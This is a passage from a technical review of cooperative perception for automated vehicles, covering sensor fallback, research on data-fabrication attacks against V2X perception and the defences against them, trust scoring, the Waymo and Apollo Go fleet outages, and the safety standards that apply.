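Suppose a roadside unit reports a car approaching from behind a building, with e = 0.8, and the favourite has a 0.2 probability of avoiding it (s = 0.2). P(safe) is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the rule rejects the favourite. A slower proposal with s = 0.95 has a P(safe) of 0.96 and passes. CoSel had collisions in 19 of the 72 scenarios with the pedestrians erased, and in 17 when its own sensors could detect them.

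Li, Que and colleagues obtained this result assuming perfect communication, and did not test message delay or pose error. The rule treats an object the same way whatever its source, so a false detection from a badly calibrated roadside unit can stop the car just as a real vehicle would.

### Falling back to the vehicle's own sensors

The obvious remedy for bad data is to ignore the partners that send them. CoSel needs no special mode for this, because a partner that sends nothing adds no factor to the product and the same rule still applies to the ego vehicle's own detections. Networks that merge features need either an intact path for the ego vehicle's own data or a second network for driving alone.

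Deciding when to switch is harder. In the table from Guo and colleagues, driving alone would have been better in only three of the eight disturbed cases. A vehicle that switched at every disturbance would have lost between 2 and 8 points in the other five. V2X-ViT, for example, should ignore late messages but keep using data with small pose errors, whereas F-Cooper should do the opposite. Delay is also easier to recognize than pose errors, because messages carry a time of measurement, as long as the clocks agree.

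A vehicle that cannot tell whether its data are late would have to weigh the risk of using late messages against the risk of ignoring punctual ones. V2X-ViT scores 11.9 points more than the single vehicle with punctual messages, but its score drops by 15.9 points when they are late. If the score fell in proportion to the share of driving time with late messages, cooperation would remain the better choice until that share reached about 75%. This is only a rough guide because there are so few routes, and an average score may hide a serious collision. Still, a fallback that triggers too readily gives up a benefit that is present most of the time.

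In the V2Xverse reruns, a permanent fallback to driving without roadside data lowers CoSel's driving score from 70.7 to 62.9 and raises the number of routes on which it gets blocked or runs out of time from 18 to 28. The effect is much larger when the pedestrians are erased from the ego vehicle's sensors, with collisions in 51 of the 72 scenarios instead of 19, because a vehicle whose sensors fail together with the radio link has nothing to fall back on.

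A car that falls back on its own sensors should drive more slowly, even if those sensors work. In many cases, the roadside unit only warns the car earlier of a danger that its own sensors would also detect. Li, Que and colleagues counted 303 episodes in which an object reported only by the roadside unit made the planner's preferred option too risky. In 73% of them, the car's own detections confirmed the danger within six seconds, typically after 1.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in 1.4 seconds.

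In the hardest scenario, a pedestrian enters the lane about one second after she becomes visible. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within that second only if it is driving at 15 km/h or less. At 50 km/h it needs 2.6 seconds. To fall back safely, the car approaching the parked truck must therefore both switch off the roadside data and slow down before it reaches the truck. If the roadside unit stops transmitting when the car is already close, there may not be enough time to slow down.

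## Experiments with false data and the assessment of trust

A car can notice when a roadside unit stops transmitting. A unit that keeps sending false data is harder to recognize because its messages can pass every security check on the radio link.

### What a signature proves

Each V2X message carries a digital signature. In the scheme that van der Ploeg and colleagues describe, a trusted authority gives every vehicle a pair of keys and a certificate. The vehicle signs its messages with the private key, which it keeps in tamper-resistant hardware, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. A valid signature proves who sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, and the sender cannot later deny having sent it. The certificate also restricts what its holder may announce, such as speed limits or traffic light phases.

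A valid signature does not guarantee that a message's content is accurate. The radio unit signs whatever values the vehicle's other systems supply, so a car with a faulty satellite receiver sends a wrong position with a valid signature. The same happens if an attacker controls the data inside the vehicle. A roadside unit at an intersection could also report a pedestrian who does not exist, or omit one behind a truck, in a correctly signed message. Faults and attacks pose the same danger to the receiving car, but an attacker, unlike a fault, may adapt to the car's defences.

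### Inserted, hidden and shifted vehicles

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, a study for the USENIX Security conference of 2024, measured what a single compromised partner can achieve. They used simulated lidar recordings with three to five connected vehicles. In 300 scenarios the partner tried to insert a vehicle within 30 metres of the ego vehicle, and in another 300 it tried to hide one. These are the success rates:

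| Fusion scheme | Vehicle inserted | Vehicle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An insertion counted as successful if any predicted box overlapped the chosen location, which is a lenient criterion. Late fusion accepts almost every false box, but it does not let one partner delete a box that another reports. This protection requires a second observer, so if only the roadside unit can see the pedestrian, no one else can supply the box it omits.

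Such attacks barely change AP. With early and intermediate fusion, AP changed by less than 4% outside the target area, so a detector can still score well while missing a critical vehicle inside that area.

For the real-vehicle part, Zhang, Jin and colleagues drove three connected cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and recorded eight scenarios. They inserted the false data into the recordings afterwards, so no car on the track acted on a false message. In one scenario, a ghost vehicle appeared in 76% of frames with early fusion and 92% with intermediate fusion, and the driving software Baidu Apollo stopped for it in the early-fusion test. In another, the false data hid an approaching vehicle while the ego vehicle was pulling out of a parking place. The approaching vehicle was missing from the first 45 of 50 frames with early fusion, and Apollo reported a collision.

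*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) examines smaller falsifications, which shift an existing vehicle's box by up to half a metre per frame. The ego vehicle's tracker treats the shifts as motion, and the ego vehicle can then predict that the other vehicle will be in its path. The predicted gap fell below 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in 19% to 50% of 102 simulated scenarios, depending on the network and the attacker's knowledge. In 45 scenarios from real recordings, this happened in only 7% to 11%.

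In a small closed-loop test, the car braked without cause in 9 of 12 scenarios. In 4 of 10 other scenarios, shifting a vehicle away from the car's path increased the collision risk.

### Checking claims against free space

Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), a defence that uses lidar's ability to detect empty space as well as objects. Each vehicle divides its surroundings into free, occupied and unknown areas and shares this map of about 10 kilobytes. A predicted bounding box in a free area suggests a ghost object, and an occupied area without a box suggests a hidden object. If maps disagree, the ego vehicle trusts its own.

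The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5%, but the results for the individual attacks in the table range from 81% to 84%. At Mcity, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time, barely more than the 20 metres it needs to stop.

CAD can check data about a place only if at least one honest vehicle observes it. In the simulated data, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the ego vehicle. The remaining 4.4% is disproportionately important because a car most needs its partners' data for places it cannot see. For example, the area behind the parked truck is marked "unknown" on the ego vehicle's map, so that map cannot reveal whether a pedestrian has been falsely added or removed there. Small objects also cause more false alarms, with a rate of about 14% for pedestrians compared with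 2% to 6% for vehicles.

CAD misses most attacks that shift a real car's reported position by half a metre. Maps from two vehicles never match exactly, so CAD has to ignore small conflicts, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao put the limit at about 2.7 square metres. A ghost car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres covers 8.1 square metres, well above that limit. If a real car of that size is shifted half a metre to the side, only 2.25 square metres of its box lie outside its true position, which is below the limit. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, CAD detected 5% to 13% of these attacks, while random guessing would detect 5%.

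Their own defence, PoseGuard, focuses on objects that could affect how the ego vehicle drives. It checks the combined detection against the one from the ego vehicle's own sensors. Where they differ, it compares the neural features that each vehicle supplied for that small area. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulation and 49% to 53% on real recordings.

However, PoseGuard depends on the attack leaving a strong trace. A weaker version still moved the box as intended in 42% to 68% of single-frame tests in simulation, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of those attempts. At ten frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate for one object also means one false alarm every two seconds on average, although the earlier comparison with the ego vehicle's own detection should remove many of them. That comparison does not help with a hidden pedestrian, because the ego vehicle has no detection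 of its own.

### Seeking agreement among partners

Another approach compares the partners with each other. According to Zhang, Zhang and Mao, ROBOSAC repeatedly combines data from random subsets of partners until the results agree, and excludes the outliers.

Comparing partners' data to detect false reports assumes that most partners are honest. Suppose the ego vehicle has five partners and samples them in pairs. If one partner is compromised, 6 of the 10 possible pairs are honest. If three are compromised and report the same nonexistent object, only 1 pair is honest, while 3 pairs agree on the false object. A shared map error could produce the same false majority without an attacker. Early deployments will often lack enough partners for a comparison, as in the V2X-Real frames where the ego vehicle had no partners within range.

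Even when most participants are honest, the majority can be wrong about a place that most of them cannot see. If four cars are waiting behind a truck that hides a pedestrian, none of them reports the pedestrian, and the roadside unit that does becomes the outlier. The software must therefore count only participants whose sensors cover the place. ETSI's object messages describe the regions that sensors cover, so this information matters for security too.

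Voting also requires vehicles to have stable identities. Van der Ploeg and colleagues warn that one attacker can pose as several vehicles, which would let a single compromised car outvote two honest ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues add that an attacker could send false data only to its victim, so other vehicles would have nothing suspicious to report.

In single-frame tests with boxes shifted by 0.5 to 2 metres, ROBOSAC detected no more than 5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it did no better than guessing. A slightly shifted box still overlaps the correct one, and the software treats the overlap as agreement.

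### Scoring partners over time

Reputation defences give each partner a score that rises when its data agree with other observations and falls when they do not. One such system, MATE, also detected at most 5% of the attacks in the same single-frame tests by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, because the scores hardly changed.

A simple formula shows another weakness. It comes from 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper by an association of car makers and telecommunications companies. For r pieces of positive evidence and s pieces of negative evidence:

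belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1. A new partner starts with an uncertainty of 1, and after 98 correct messages, belief in it is 0.98. If it then sends ten false messages, which takes one second at ten messages a second, belief falls only to 0.89. Giving recent evidence more weight would make belief fall faster, but a few chance errors could then ruin an honest partner's score.

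Reputation scoring assumes that a partner behaves consistently and keeps the same identity. Vehicles change their certificates often to protect their drivers' privacy, and each change resets any score tied to the certificate. Reputation scoring suits roadside units better because they stay in one place and have no journeys to conceal. But a passing car collects only a few seconds of evidence about a unit, so it would need other vehicles' records and would have to trust those too.

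### What trust gates cost

A defence can also reduce performance when there is no fault or attack. Zhao and colleagues, whose audit found that one noisy partner lowered AP by only 0.7 points, also tested two trust gates, which limit the influence of partners with low scores. The gate that compared partners with the roadside unit lowered AP by 13.3 points to 81.5, and the one that compared them with the ego vehicle lowered it by 21.1 points to 73.7.

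Zhao and colleagues explain that, with no threat present, the gates mostly suppressed useful data from honest partners. This cannot be the whole explanation. The ego vehicle alone reaches 88.4, so discarding all partner data would have lowered the result by only 6.4 points. The gates must therefore also have disturbed the fusion itself, possibly because the network had never learned to work with partly suppressed features.

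The scores behind the gates were not very reliable either. The score based on the roadside unit had an area under the curve of 0.785, so it ranked a trustworthy partner above an untrustworthy one in 78.5% of random pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The score based on the ego vehicle reached 0.685, and 0.651 when the vehicle's own pose was wrong.

The result is evidence against these two gates only under one mild disturbance. Zhao and colleagues point out that they did not test a corruption optimized against the detector, where a defence might be worthwhile. AP might understate the benefit there, because it changed little when Zhang, Jin and colleagues hid single vehicles. A fair test would count dangerous ghosts and hidden road users with and without the gate, and measure how much the gate degrades performance in ordinary traffic.

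### Comparing actual with required trust

How trustworthy data must be before a car uses it depends on what the car is about to do. Showing the driver a warning requires less certainty than braking hard. 5GAA therefore proposes calculating two values. The actual trustworthiness level expresses the current evidence about the data as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The required trustworthiness level sets a minimum for belief and maximums for disbelief and uncertainty, and the manufacturer derives it from a risk analysis during design.

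In the white paper's example, a car ahead brakes hard and reports this by radio, and the following car must decide whether to brake automatically. The required level for the integrity of the position data follows from three calculations:

- The worst relevant risk is at level 3 of 5. With a chosen baseline of 0.2, belief must be at least 0.2 + (3 − 1) × 0.8/5 = 0.52.
- The possible damage is severe for safety, moderate for finances and major for operation. Weighted by importance, the impact is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.825, so disbelief may be at most 1 − 0.825 = 0.175.
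- The system needs high assurance but cannot detect attacks, so its tolerance for uncertainty is at level 2 of 5. Uncertainty may be at most 2/5 = 0.4.

To determine the actual trust level, the following car uses three checks of the sensor data, covering transmission errors, network disruptions and the isolation of the software that handles the data. It also considers that the car ahead rates its own sensor as fully trustworthy, and weights this rating according to a check of that car's software.

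5GAA combines the evidence in two ways without saying so. The published levels for the first two cases below match a rule that adds up the evidence, while those for the other three are plain averages. The fourth column applies the adding rule to all five cases. Each triple gives belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

| Checks of the sensor data | Software check of the car ahead | Published actual level | Adding rule throughout | Meets the required level? |
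|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passed, 1 failed | Passed | (0.66, 0.11, 0.23) | (0.67, 0.11, 0.22) | Yes |
| 3 passed | Passed | (0.77, 0, 0.22) | (0.78, 0, 0.22) | Yes |
| 1 passed, 2 failed | Passed | (0.43, 0.20, 0.37) | (0.56, 0.22, 0.22) | No |
| 3 failed | Passed | (0.33, 0.30, 0.37) | (0.44, 0.33, 0.22) | No |
| 2 passed, 1 failed | Failed | (0.20, 0.27, 0.54) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | No |

The decisions are the same either way, but they depend heavily on the thresholds. These come from the analysis of sensor data inside a vehicle. For the integrity of received V2X messages, the white paper derives much looser thresholds of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, partly because it rates the safety impact of a false location as negligible. With those thresholds and the adding rule, even the case with three failed checks would pass, because the self-assessment of the car ahead counts as much as four pieces of positive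 evidence, although it rests on a single software check.

The strength of the response can also depend on how trusted the data are. 5GAA suggests braking at up to 8 m/s² on the most trusted data, and at up to 4 m/s² on data that meet the required level less clearly, until the car's own sensors confirm the danger. (The text seems to swap these two cases when it assigns the values.) Data just below the required level could still justify braking at 2 m/s². Gentle braking limits the harm from a false message but may not prevent a collision if the message is true, because the braking distances from 50 km/h at these three rates are about 12, 24 and 48 metres.

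5GAA also splits trust in a measurement into integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with it, and accuracy, but the example calculates only integrity. A roadside camera that is 1.2 metres out of alignment could therefore pass every check in the table. The white paper presents the numbers as an illustration, describes the use of required levels for safety as experimental, and leaves open how to set the weight of missing evidence, which is the 2 in the formula.

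### Responding to false data at an intersection

The SECREDAS demonstrator in Helmond combined several checks with responses to them at a real intersection. Van der Ploeg and colleagues tested five scenarios, including false object lists from the roadside, a car that announces a stop but runs the red light, and traffic lights that all announce green.

The checks compare claims with physical observations or simple rules. To test an object list, the car compares the reported motion of a pedestrian or cyclist with a motion model and its own sensor data. The roadside camera exposes the car that runs the red light, because the speed it observes contradicts the car's messages. For the traffic lights, software only has to check whether conflicting directions have green at the same time. This check needs neither a second observer nor a reputation, but it works only where the rules exclude certain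 combinations.

After an alarm, the system warned drivers on their displays and pedestrians on their phones, and the roadside unit sent the traffic lights a request to change to red or flashing orange. Van der Ploeg and colleagues concede that this request may fail if the traffic light system is itself under attack. They report working demonstrations but no detection or false-alarm rates, and leave these measurements to future work.

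In the remaining scenario, a car detected manipulated images from its own camera. It warned the other vehicles and then deleted its certificates, so they would no longer accept its messages. This stops the false data from spreading, but it also removes any correct detections the car was sharing. Vehicles that relied on those detections have to slow down, as they would after losing a partner for any other reason.

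## What failures of deployed fleets show

Stopping is the simplest fallback for a vehicle that has lost information it needs. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, many driverless taxis stopped in a single evening, and the stopped cars became a hazard. Both fleets depend on a control centre, so the cause can lie outside the individual car.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

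A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In some cases, though, a car asks remote staff to confirm that it can cross and waits for their answer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the staff advise the car but do not take control of it.

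Waymo (2026) gave its timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's version, which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained.

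| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross without notable problems | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the burning substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number | Waymo |
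| After 5:14 p.m. | A stopped car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine's route, and are still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the same fire | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak | SFMTA |
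| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive replies that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

The first two rows do not necessarily conflict, because the city's records do not give the reason the car at the substation had stopped.

Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of about two stops per vehicle, and some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve it.

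The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams and leaves out waits of less than two minutes, so it measures the effect on traffic only roughly. Waymo reports in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every counted stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of these crossings would have involved a counted stop.

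The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, the cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these counts too low because staff put emergencies before record-keeping. It also documents at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car themselves, while Waymo knows of two.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had also raised the number of emergency calls by about 40%, so the stopped cars took up dispatchers' time when they were already handling more calls than usual. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

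Waymo blames the surge of requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars also lost contact when the 5G network failed. Waymo's filing does not mention this, and a complete loss of contact would not fit a surge of requests that reached the remote staff. A partial loss could still have made the problem worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could be a further cause, since it can create longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Waymo's figures do not separate these two effects.

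### How a queue of requests builds up

Suppose 300 vehicles each send a request to remote staff every two minutes, for a total of 150 requests a minute. If there are 50 staff and each request takes one of them 30 seconds, they clear 100 a minute, so the queue grows by 50 a minute.

The growth then slows, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Once the staff are fully busy, 300 cars share 100 answers a minute, so each car gets one every three minutes on average. It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for one, so a third of the fleet is stationary at any moment.

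The same calculation, which ignores random variation, gives very different results when one number changes:

| Case | Length of each stop | Share of the fleet stationary |
|---|---|---|
| 300 vehicles, 50 staff, 30 seconds per request | 1 minute | 33% |
| 600 vehicles instead of 300 | 4 minutes | 67% |
| 60 seconds per request instead of 30 | 4 minutes | 67% |
| One request every four minutes of driving instead of two | 30 seconds | 11% |

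Doubling either the fleet or the time per request makes each stop four times as long. The time per request could double in a real blackout, because a jammed intersection is harder to judge than an empty one. Lengthening a stop from one minute to four also takes it past the CPUC's 120-second threshold, so it enters the official statistics. A fleet can therefore seem to cope for hours and then have hundreds of recorded stops after a modest increase in load.

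That pattern fits Waymo's account of the afternoon. City supervisors questioned the company at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director said the cars handled the early stages of the blackout with few problems, but made more and more checks as it continued into the evening.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote staff for about 3,000 Waymo vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. It is unclear whether 70 is the total or the number on duty. CBS News describes it as the number at any given time, while the San Francisco County Transportation Authority notes that Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

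One person for every 43 vehicles may be enough on a normal day, because the cars need help at unrelated times. If 3,000 vehicles each sent one request an hour, the average would be 50 a minute, and the number in a given minute would almost never exceed 75 by chance. In a blackout, the requests share a cause and are no longer independent. If 800 of the cars each began sending a request every five minutes, they would add about 160 a minute.

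Waymo told the supervisors that it analyses demand closely and can increase remote assistance to match. In December, however, less than an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of service. The cars did recognize the dark traffic lights. But handover to an operator, which the ISO/IEC draft accepts as a means of robustness, also requires enough operators for all the vehicles that may need one at once.

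### Why stopping is safer for one car than for a fleet

A single car that is unsure about a dark intersection avoids a collision by waiting. Other drivers can usually go around it, and remote staff answer quickly. When many cars wait, they block lanes in several directions, and remote staff take longer to answer.

Stopped cars can also block cars that have already received an answer from the control centre. Smith points to pictures of Waymo vehicles blocking other Waymo vehicles. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the control centre handles each car separately. The crews who retrieve cars have to drive through the same traffic.

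The effect on emergency services grows quickly too. If an ambulance passes 20 intersections, each with a 0.1% chance of being blocked by a stopped car, it has a 2% chance of meeting at least one blockage. If the chance at each intersection rises to 5%, the chance of meeting at least one blockage rises to 64%.

Suspending the service does not clear the roads immediately. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark intersections, so the recall may have produced more requests. This would help explain why reports of stopped cars peaked after 5:55 p.m.

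Smith questions whether waiting in a traffic lane should count as a fallback. Under the SAE standard, a Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. The standard sets no minimum level of safety for that condition, and Smith has proposed adding one. He argues that Level 3 is a better classification for a car that simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not.

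Experts also disagree about how to reduce the risk. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, blames the dependence on a connection, which he says regulators required. He thinks the cars would be safer with less human involvement. More staff would help only while the radio link works, but nobody can correct a car that decides alone and misjudges the intersection.

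### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Far less is known about the failure of Apollo Go, the driverless-taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at around 9 p.m., according to EVMagz. Their official notice described numerous cars stopped in the middle of roads and unable to move, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). A traffic police officer gave the figure of at least 100 vehicles in a video published by a news outlet, but the notice did not include it.

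The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause and continued to investigate. The term could mean a fault in the driving software, Baidu's servers or the radio link. According to Firstpost, the police also said that passengers got out safely and nobody was injured.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes one passenger's account. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road, and a journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency call system responded.

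If this account is accurate, his car could still drive, and its fallback was to wait in a traffic lane for help. Videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Waiting for help is more dangerous on an elevated road than at an intersection, because drivers coming from behind do not expect a stopped vehicle there.

Wang also quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and the control centre was more likely than a failure of the driving software. So many cars stopping at once suggests a shared cause, but a faulty software update or a failed server could have the same effect. Zhu's explanation remains an expert opinion. Baidu had made no public statement when Wang's article appeared, and City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes an Apollo Go representative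 who claimed to know nothing of a widespread fault.

The two fleets may therefore have failed in different ways. In San Francisco, requests reached the control centre faster than its staff could answer them. In Wuhan, the cars may have lost contact with the control centre altogether, in which case more staff would not have helped.

### What operators and regulators changed

After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can now also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the example above, halving the rate of requests shortened each stop from one minute to 30 seconds.

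With the second change, cars cross more dark intersections without a human check. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment. Judging whether it is safe to drop some of them would require knowing how often remote staff had told a car not to cross, and Waymo's filing does not include this number.

At the March hearing, Waymo also reported better training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It did not say how many staff it had added for surges and would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages. In its filing, the company argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's current rulemaking.

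California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that companies must then direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes.

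These rules would have shortened the 53-minute call, but a quick answer does not guarantee that the car moves. A deputy fire chief told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stopped vehicle. An order to leave an area also has little effect on a car queuing for permission to cross, unless the order takes priority over the queue.

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards to stop driverless taxis from blocking first responders. In November, the DMV ordered Waymo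 off California's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones, so it does not concern remote assistance.

San Francisco had asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to make this an early priority. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, deals instead with matters such as exemptions, permits, airports and vehicles built without driver controls.

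A few weeks after the Wuhan failure, China suspended new permits for automated driving nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Companies could not add vehicles, start new tests or expand to more cities. A suspension stops the number of cars that can fail together from rising, but it does not make existing cars less dependent on a shared system.

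### Why crash statistics miss these events

At the March hearing, Waymo cited an 88% reduction in serious-injury crashes in San Francisco compared with human drivers. Even if correct, this figure does not measure the disruption caused during the blackout, because an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late does not count as a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that also found fewer serious crashes but new disruptions to emergency services.

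Collision rates per kilometre barely change even when a mass failure causes collisions. By October 2025, Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 140 million kilometres without a safety operator. If ten of the stopped cars in Wuhan had been hit from behind, the fleet's collision rate would have risen by only about 0.07 per million kilometres. A better measure would be the largest number of vehicles stopped at the same time, along with where and for how long they stopped. San Francisco has asked for the number, duration and location of stops, but Waymo treats its regular reports of them as confidential.

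Two prominent failures also cannot show how often fleets handle disruptions successfully. Waymo reports that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, which attracted much less attention.

### How far V2X is deployed

Waymo's explanation and the reports from Wuhan concern links between cars and a control centre, not cars sharing detections with each other, so they provide no evidence about misplaced boxes or false object lists. However, a power cut that turns off the traffic lights could also disrupt cooperative perception, because any roadside unit without a backup supply would switch off. Every car that relied on those units would then need its fallback at the same time.

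Few pairs of cars can exchange V2V messages today. Zhao and colleagues cite a 6% share of connected vehicles for one American corridor. If those vehicles are spread evenly, only 0.36% of random pairs of vehicles there could exchange messages. A roadside unit needs only one connected vehicle to be useful, so it can help earlier in a roll-out.

The American national plan emphasizes intersections. Zhao and colleagues report that it lists about $200 million of active grant-funded projects and aims to equip a quarter of the signalized intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. If the plan meets that target and 6% of vehicles are connected, only about 1.5% of vehicle arrivals at signalized intersections in those areas would involve both a connected car and an equipped intersection. Some of the equipment may send only the state of the traffic lights, not a list of detected road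 users.

Some connected vehicles, such as Volkswagen's cooperative cars in Europe, send messages about their own state that do not list the objects they detect, so counting connected vehicles overstates how many take part in cooperative perception.

Zhao and colleagues describe benchmark accuracy as the main published evidence of what a roadside unit contributes. A field record of failures would have to include more than collisions. For each dangerous event, investigators would need the messages received, when the data in them were measured, and what the ego vehicle detected by itself. Without the vehicle's own detections, they could not tell whether cooperation had caused the error or failed to correct it.

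Such a record would also need to cover a lot of driving. Suppose 1,000 connected cars each travel 10,000 kilometres a year, a tenth of it within range of a unit that shares detections. Together they travel one million kilometres a year within range. If cooperation causes, on average, one dangerous error per million of those kilometres, there is a 37% chance that a year passes without one.

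## What standards and law accept as proof

Cooperative vehicles have driven too little for crash statistics to prove they are safe. A maker therefore has to build a safety case before selling such a vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Standards describe how to produce the evidence, and the law determines which authority judges it.

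### What the standards cover

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the relevant standard depends on the cause. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken memory chip. If every part worked but the detector had never learned to recognize pedestrians in dark coats at dusk, two documents apply: ISO 21448, on hazards without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. ISO/SAE 21434 covers security, including software tampering. The ISO/IEC 24029 series applies to neural networks in any industry.

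| Standard | What the maker has to show | Level | Data from another company's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems cause no unreasonable risk | Component and vehicle | The maker can treat a lost message as a fault, but the partner's equipment is out of scope |
| ISO 21448 | The car is safe enough even when nothing is broken | Mainly vehicle | The maker can analyse how a misplaced object leads to danger, but the partner has no duties |
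| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI in the vehicle cause no unreasonable risk | Component, with effects on the vehicle | Includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | A neural network stays within stated limits when its input changes | Component | No specific rules |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | The maker has identified threats and manages them throughout the vehicle's life | Component and vehicle | Covers the car's radio interface, but not the partner's equipment |

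None of these documents covers the whole cooperative system, and they also leave gaps within the vehicle. Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, a report from the EU project AITHENA, find that ISO 26262 does not adequately address unfamiliar data. ISO 21448 offers no specific method to ensure that a model trained on limited data will work safely elsewhere, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not go into particular techniques such as deep neural networks. The newer ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from design to operation, but Wijbenga and colleagues think it needs more detail on model updates and on data that change over time.

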